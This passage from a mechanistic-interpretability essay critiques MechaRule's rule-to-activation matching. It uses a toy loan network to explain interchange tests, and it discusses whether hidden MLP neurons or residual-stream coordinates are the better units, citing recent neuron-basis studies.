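Suppose two approved applicants have high incomes. The first has no debt and no permanent job, so h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. The second has debt and a permanent job, so h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. If the analyst copies the second applicant's h₁ into the first applicant's run, the total falls to 0 and the network refuses. Copying X in the first program also leads to a refusal, as it should if X corresponds to h₁. In the rule list, U and V are false for both applicants, so copying either one changes nothing and the program still approves. Neither variable can therefore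 correspond to h₁, even though the list predicts every decision.

MechaRule does not include this test. It replaces activations with averages rather than with activations from other inputs, and its rules are not steps in a program that could reproduce the model's computation.

The test becomes less strict as it allows more complex ways of matching variables to activations. A variable may correspond to a combination of many activations, so researchers often search for a mathematical transformation that separates the variables before they make the swap. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complex transformation can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly even though they could not do the task.

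The reason is that a powerful enough transformation can itself compute whatever variable the program needs. If every input produces different activations, the transformation can identify the input from them, compute the variable, and write back a state that leads to the required output. The small loan network is partly protected because all five refused applicants produce h₁ = h₂ = 0, so no transformation could tell them apart, but large networks rarely discard so much information.

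A common remedy is to allow only simple matches, such as single units or linear combinations of units. Passing the test is then more informative, but only if the network stores its variables in that form. Even simple matches may not be unique, as Méloux and colleagues found with similar swaps on their tiny networks.

### Which internal parts to use

Connecting rules to parts of a network requires choosing the parts. In an MLP, each hidden neuron has an activation aᵢ and a fixed list of output weights wᵢ. The MLP adds the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all its neurons to the residual stream. MechaRule uses the individual coordinates of that sum as its parts, so each one mixes contributions from thousands of hidden neurons. Sovrano and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", but they are not the hidden neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied in arithmetic.

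Recent evidence that neurons are interpretable concerns hidden neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it added "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

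The companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), defines a neuron by its activation and fixed output vector. This confirms that the article's units are not MechaRule's coordinates, so the 1% figure gives no reason to expect that each of those coordinates has a single meaning. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models probably compress many features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. If so, MechaRule ablates units that are especially likely to mix several meanings. MechaRule's framework also allows hidden neurons, and trying them would be an obvious next experiment.

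Other studies also favour hidden neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, and that using neurons avoids training a separate network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

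Model size remains an obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a short and accurate rule, a reader would have to combine far more rules to follow one of the largest model's predictions.
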